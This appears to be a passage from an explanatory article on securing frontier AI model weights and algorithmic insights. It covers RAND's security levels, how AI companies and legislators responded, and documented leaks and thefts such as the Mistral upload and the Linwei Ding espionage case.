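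### The secrets that are not weights

Ladish and Heim wanted to protect more than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues return to one part of that broader goal, protecting algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief with the necessary chips and engineers can use a stolen insight in every model they train afterwards.

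The researchers consulted 20 experts, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They list 44 attack vectors, six of them new, in the same nine categories. Most of the new ones exist because people can see or talk about an insight. Former employees remember what they worked on, and current employees can accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party. A company's own AI tools can also leak insights, as when a coding assistant with broad access shows one team's secrets to another.

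Five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the levels for weights and cover the same five classes of attacker. A company may choose different levels for the two, such as the fourth for its weights and only the second for its insights. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, the company informally shares insights only with the teams that need them. ISL3 adds formal compartments and labels for sensitive documents. ISL4 separates the compartments with encryption and adds rules that affect employees' private lives, including rules on foreign travel and a duty to report relationships. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work remotely on protected insights, and staff might live on site.

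Brundage's two technical arguments fail for insights, because an insight can be tiny and many researchers may need it to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the first two security levels cheap and the third achievable for an ordinary company, but they expect ISL4 and ISL5 to change how a company works and perhaps to require government help. Their experts mostly agreed that strong protection would be necessary against states and very expensive, but disagreed about when it would be worth the money. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered advanced physical measures, such as shielded rooms, essential against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether these were necessary or worth the expense.

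The researchers deliberately don't say which insights a company should protect. If Ladish is right that source code matters more than weights for catastrophic risk, the LessWrong commenter's objection is strongest here, because dividing up a research team slows down the people who are trying to be careful. Neither RAND report sets security levels for chip designs held by suppliers or strategic information held by governance researchers, both of which are on Ladish and Heim's list.

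## The post's reception and what AI companies did

Ladish and Heim's essay did fairly well with its first readers and later appeared mostly in reading lists. By late November 2026, it had 134 points and eight comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers vote on posts, according to the forum's *Information security* topic page. Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 post had 187 points and 35 comments, and Ladish's 2024 talk had 73 points and three comments. The scores suggest that regular visitors liked the essay, but they aren't evidence that anyone at an AI company changed anything because of it.

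By May 2024, five later posts on the two forums had linked to Ladish and Heim's essay. Three are lists or surveys (of possible projects, research agendas and safety strategies), one announces a course on machine learning safety, and one is about theories of alignment. The essay is also one of only three works that the Effective Altruism Forum's page recommends as further reading. People seem to have used it as an introduction.

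Some comments raised points the essay had left out. One reader asked whether better security methods would also help malicious groups, such as totalitarian governments. Ladish replied that offensive skills can be misused, but that he wasn't very worried, because the field was already large and American hackers had good reasons to stay within the law. He was more concerned about people using AI to create hacking tools. This didn't really answer the question about governments, since a published guide to protecting AI projects is just as useful to a state that wants to hide a reckless one.

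In the same public exchange, Ladish, who worked at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, said bluntly that many AI companies were being "pretty irresponsible with their publishing".

The LessWrong commenter who had worked at two large technology companies gave more specific advice than the essay did. The commenter tentatively suggested that small companies use Google's office and cloud services, turn on its advanced account protection and give staff Chromebooks, laptops that run very little software locally. The commenter estimated that this would provide 80–90% of the practical protection Google's own employees have.

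### Did the essay influence RAND?

RAND published a short interim report on securing model weights in 2023 and the full report in May 2024. Both reports cover the same threat as the essay, and two people connect them to it.

In the acknowledgements of its 2024 report, RAND thanks Heim and ten others for "editing, reviewing, and strategic thinking", without saying who did what. Ladish said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that he had talked to the report's authors, especially Dan Lahav and Sella Nevo. But he mentioned these conversations to explain how much they had influenced him, so they are better evidence that RAND influenced his later views than that his essay influenced RAND.

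There is little sign that RAND's researchers drew on the text itself. The first two chapters of the 2024 report, which explain why weights need protection, cite news stories, government statements and company policies, but not the essay. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode, Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo how his team did the research. He described more than a year of interviews, workshops and reading, but didn't mention the essay. The episode's further reading includes interviews with DasSarma and Heim, but also omits the essay.

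The similarity of the arguments doesn't settle the matter, because people who know the field tend to recommend the same things. In some ways RAND's recommendations are closer to the LessWrong comment than to the essay, but it would be odd to conclude that RAND got its security levels from the comment. The commenter recommended Chromebooks, which RAND gives as an example of the stripped-down devices it wants at SL4. The commenter also wanted several people to approve each change, and RAND asks for similar approval at SL3. The commenter complained that machine learning software is a jumble of packages from many sources, and RAND thinks popular machine learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review.

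Heim's contribution to the 2024 report is therefore the strongest link. He presumably brought the concerns he had written about in 2022 to the report, but he would have had those concerns even if he had never published them.

The essay is very unlikely to have alerted Anthropic's security team to a danger the team had overlooked. Ladish, who co-wrote it, was on the team, and by his account the only other member was Ben Mann, who gave feedback on it. The essay may have helped with recruitment, which Ladish was working on.

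### From two part-timers to a few dozen

By February 2024 Anthropic's security team had grown to a few dozen people and expected to double soon. Jason Clinton, who had come from Google, led it. Ladish was by then speaking about the company from outside, but Filan introduced him as someone who had helped build the team.

Clinton was also recruiting. In March 2023 he advertised a book club on the Effective Altruism Forum for people who wanted to move into information security, and his post got 170 points, more than Ladish and Heim's essay. Ladish and Heim had promised a second post with career advice, but it doesn't seem to have appeared, as it is missing from the forum's list, which runs to November 2026. The book club partly made up for its absence, as did a career review that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, published in January 2023.

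For SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the organisation's staff, whichever is larger. A team of 36 would be enough for a company of up to 720 employees. For SL4, RAND recommends about 100 people, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience of state-level hacking. It also wants the team to have "unreasonable" power to refuse compromises with developers, product managers and the company's leaders. Even after doubling, a team of 36 would be too small for SL4.

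This fits Ladish's guess in the same talk that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. He called it an informed guess and thought companies varied quite a bit. He believed commercial incentives might take them to SL3, and some to SL4, but he very much doubted they would reach SL5 by themselves.

His reason was the cost. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the budget of an AI company, or of the AI division of a larger one, though he said this wasn't a well-calibrated estimate. If two companies each have $3 billion and one spends a third of it on security, it has $2 billion left for everything else, while a competitor that spends almost nothing on security has about 50% more. The company that invested in security might well fall behind, and the model it was protecting would then be only the second best.

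Ladish also repeated a suggestion from RAND's interim report that some of the necessary research might take as long as five years. Counting from his talk, that would be early 2029. He said he didn't know enough to judge the estimate and invited people to prove it wrong. The estimate covers only research, and to reach SL5 a company would still have to pay for the results and put them into practice.

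### Asking the government for help

Ladish concluded that companies would need heavy government involvement to reach SL5. The LessWrong commenter had said much the same in 2022, adding that even the American intelligence agencies had not kept all spies out of their ranks.

Ladish's best reason concerns testing. A company normally tests its defences by hiring professional hackers to attack them, but they can't legally plant spies among its employees, break into its suppliers or threaten people, as a hostile state can. Ladish also thought state hackers were much more skilled than the best commercial testers. Without a government's help, a company could spend a third of its budget on security and still not know whether that was enough.

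He had other reasons. Stopping intruders from walking into a data centre and leaving with the hard drives requires, in the end, armed guards. Hiring laws limit what a company can ask job candidates, while a government has experience in vetting people and catching spies. He also thought a few large projects would be easier to defend than many small ones, because the weakest company would otherwise be an easy target.

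But he didn't want to hand the whole problem to the government. He thought most of the best defenders worked at technology companies, which pay better and understand AI systems better. Governments also get hacked, as when Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, including the forms where applicants for security clearance describe their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. According to Ladish, the theft exposed CIA officers posing as diplomats, because their names were missing from a database that should have contained them.

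That breach is also a problem for his own proposal. If the government vetted AI company employees, it would collect the same sort of information about them, which a foreign intelligence service could use to identify people to blackmail. Vetting might still be worthwhile, but the records would need protection too.

Ladish said he didn't have a clear plan, but he mentioned partial nationalisation and having the government secure the computing facilities as possibilities. He was also quite worried about a government having exclusive control of such a powerful technology, and wanted ways to hold the government accountable. RAND has since published a separate report on how the US government and AI developers could strengthen the industry's security.

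### Promises and laws

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Under both, the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises stronger safeguards, including better security, if a model crosses a threshold.

Anthropic's policy uses "AI safety levels", which are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels. As Ladish explained, an AI safety level describes how capable a model is and what precautions should follow. A RAND level describes which attackers a system can keep out.

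The difference mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic applied the third of its AI safety levels to Claude Opus 4. The security standard for that level was aimed mainly at criminals and other attackers outside government. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, and Anthropic had narrowed it further that month to exclude sophisticated insiders. The standard therefore didn't cover the attackers who most worried Ladish and Heim. Anthropic was candid about this limit, which was realistic if Ladish was right about the cost of stopping such attackers, but the standard fell far short of the extraordinary effort he and Heim had called for.

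Google DeepMind used RAND's work more directly when it revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025 to recommend specific RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous abilities. Any influence the 2022 essay had on the revised framework probably came through RAND.

RAND had offered its security levels as a way to compare measures with the attackers they should stop, and had warned that they were not meant to serve as a standard. It set up no process for checking whether a company had reached a given level. A company that says it is at SL3 is mostly relying on its own assessment, unless it lets outsiders test the claim. Companies can also rewrite voluntary policies, as Anthropic did.

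Laws are harder to change, but the early ones required little. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the federal government who owned and held the weights of certain powerful models and how the developers protected them. A developer with poor security could have complied by describing it accurately. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

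California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure the weights of unreleased models. The European Union's AI Act is stricter, at least as written. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. But what counts as adequate depends on the attacker, and RAND devised its levels to define how much security each kind of attacker calls for.

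### What people have leaked, stolen or copied

The two best-known losses of weights were leaks that had little to do with espionage. In 2023 someone put Meta's original LLaMA model online. Nevo told Rodriguez that Meta had been giving the model to almost anyone who asked and had planned to release it openly anyway. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral anonymously uploaded one of Mistral's models to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive jokingly suggested that the uploader consider crediting the company.

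RAND counts the Meta and Mistral leaks as one, or arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time. They show that nobody can take a model back once it is online. They are much weaker evidence of how well a company could protect weights it was determined to keep secret, since neither Meta nor Mistral was trying very hard.

Insider theft is closer to what Ladish and Heim had in mind. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China. American prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets in January 2026. He took designs rather than model weights, which supports the essay's broad view of what needs protection.

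In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The company believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. In October 2026, according to the title of a post on the EA Forum, OpenAI found a recording device in one of its offices. A hidden microphone could pick up a research idea that an employee can explain in a sentence, though it couldn't copy terabytes of model weights.

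Others copy a model without breaking in, through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of the Chinese company DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. The copier gets some of the original's abilities but not its weights, so securing the weights better wouldn't prevent it. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors and recommends monitoring users' queries for suspicious patterns.

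None of these cases involves a government caught stealing the weights of a frontier model, but that is only weak evidence that no government has done so. Ladish pointed out that most of the targets listed in leaked records from the National Security Agency, an American spy agency, have never turned up in public reports of hacking. Victims often don't know they have been hacked. Nevo described how Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in software updates from a company called SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the hackers picked out more than 200 for closer attention, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and the cybersecurity company FireEye. The hackers had access for about 14 months before anyone noticed.

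Victims who know about a break-in may not disclose it. OpenAI told its employees about the 2023 break-in that April, but the public didn't learn of it until July 2024.

Ladish went further in his talk, saying he expected that states had already stolen model weights or other crucial secrets. He thought this had not been catastrophic only because the models of the time weren't dangerous enough. His expectation is reasonable given how often states have succeeded against other well-defended targets, but it is a guess, and the public record would look much the same if he were wrong.
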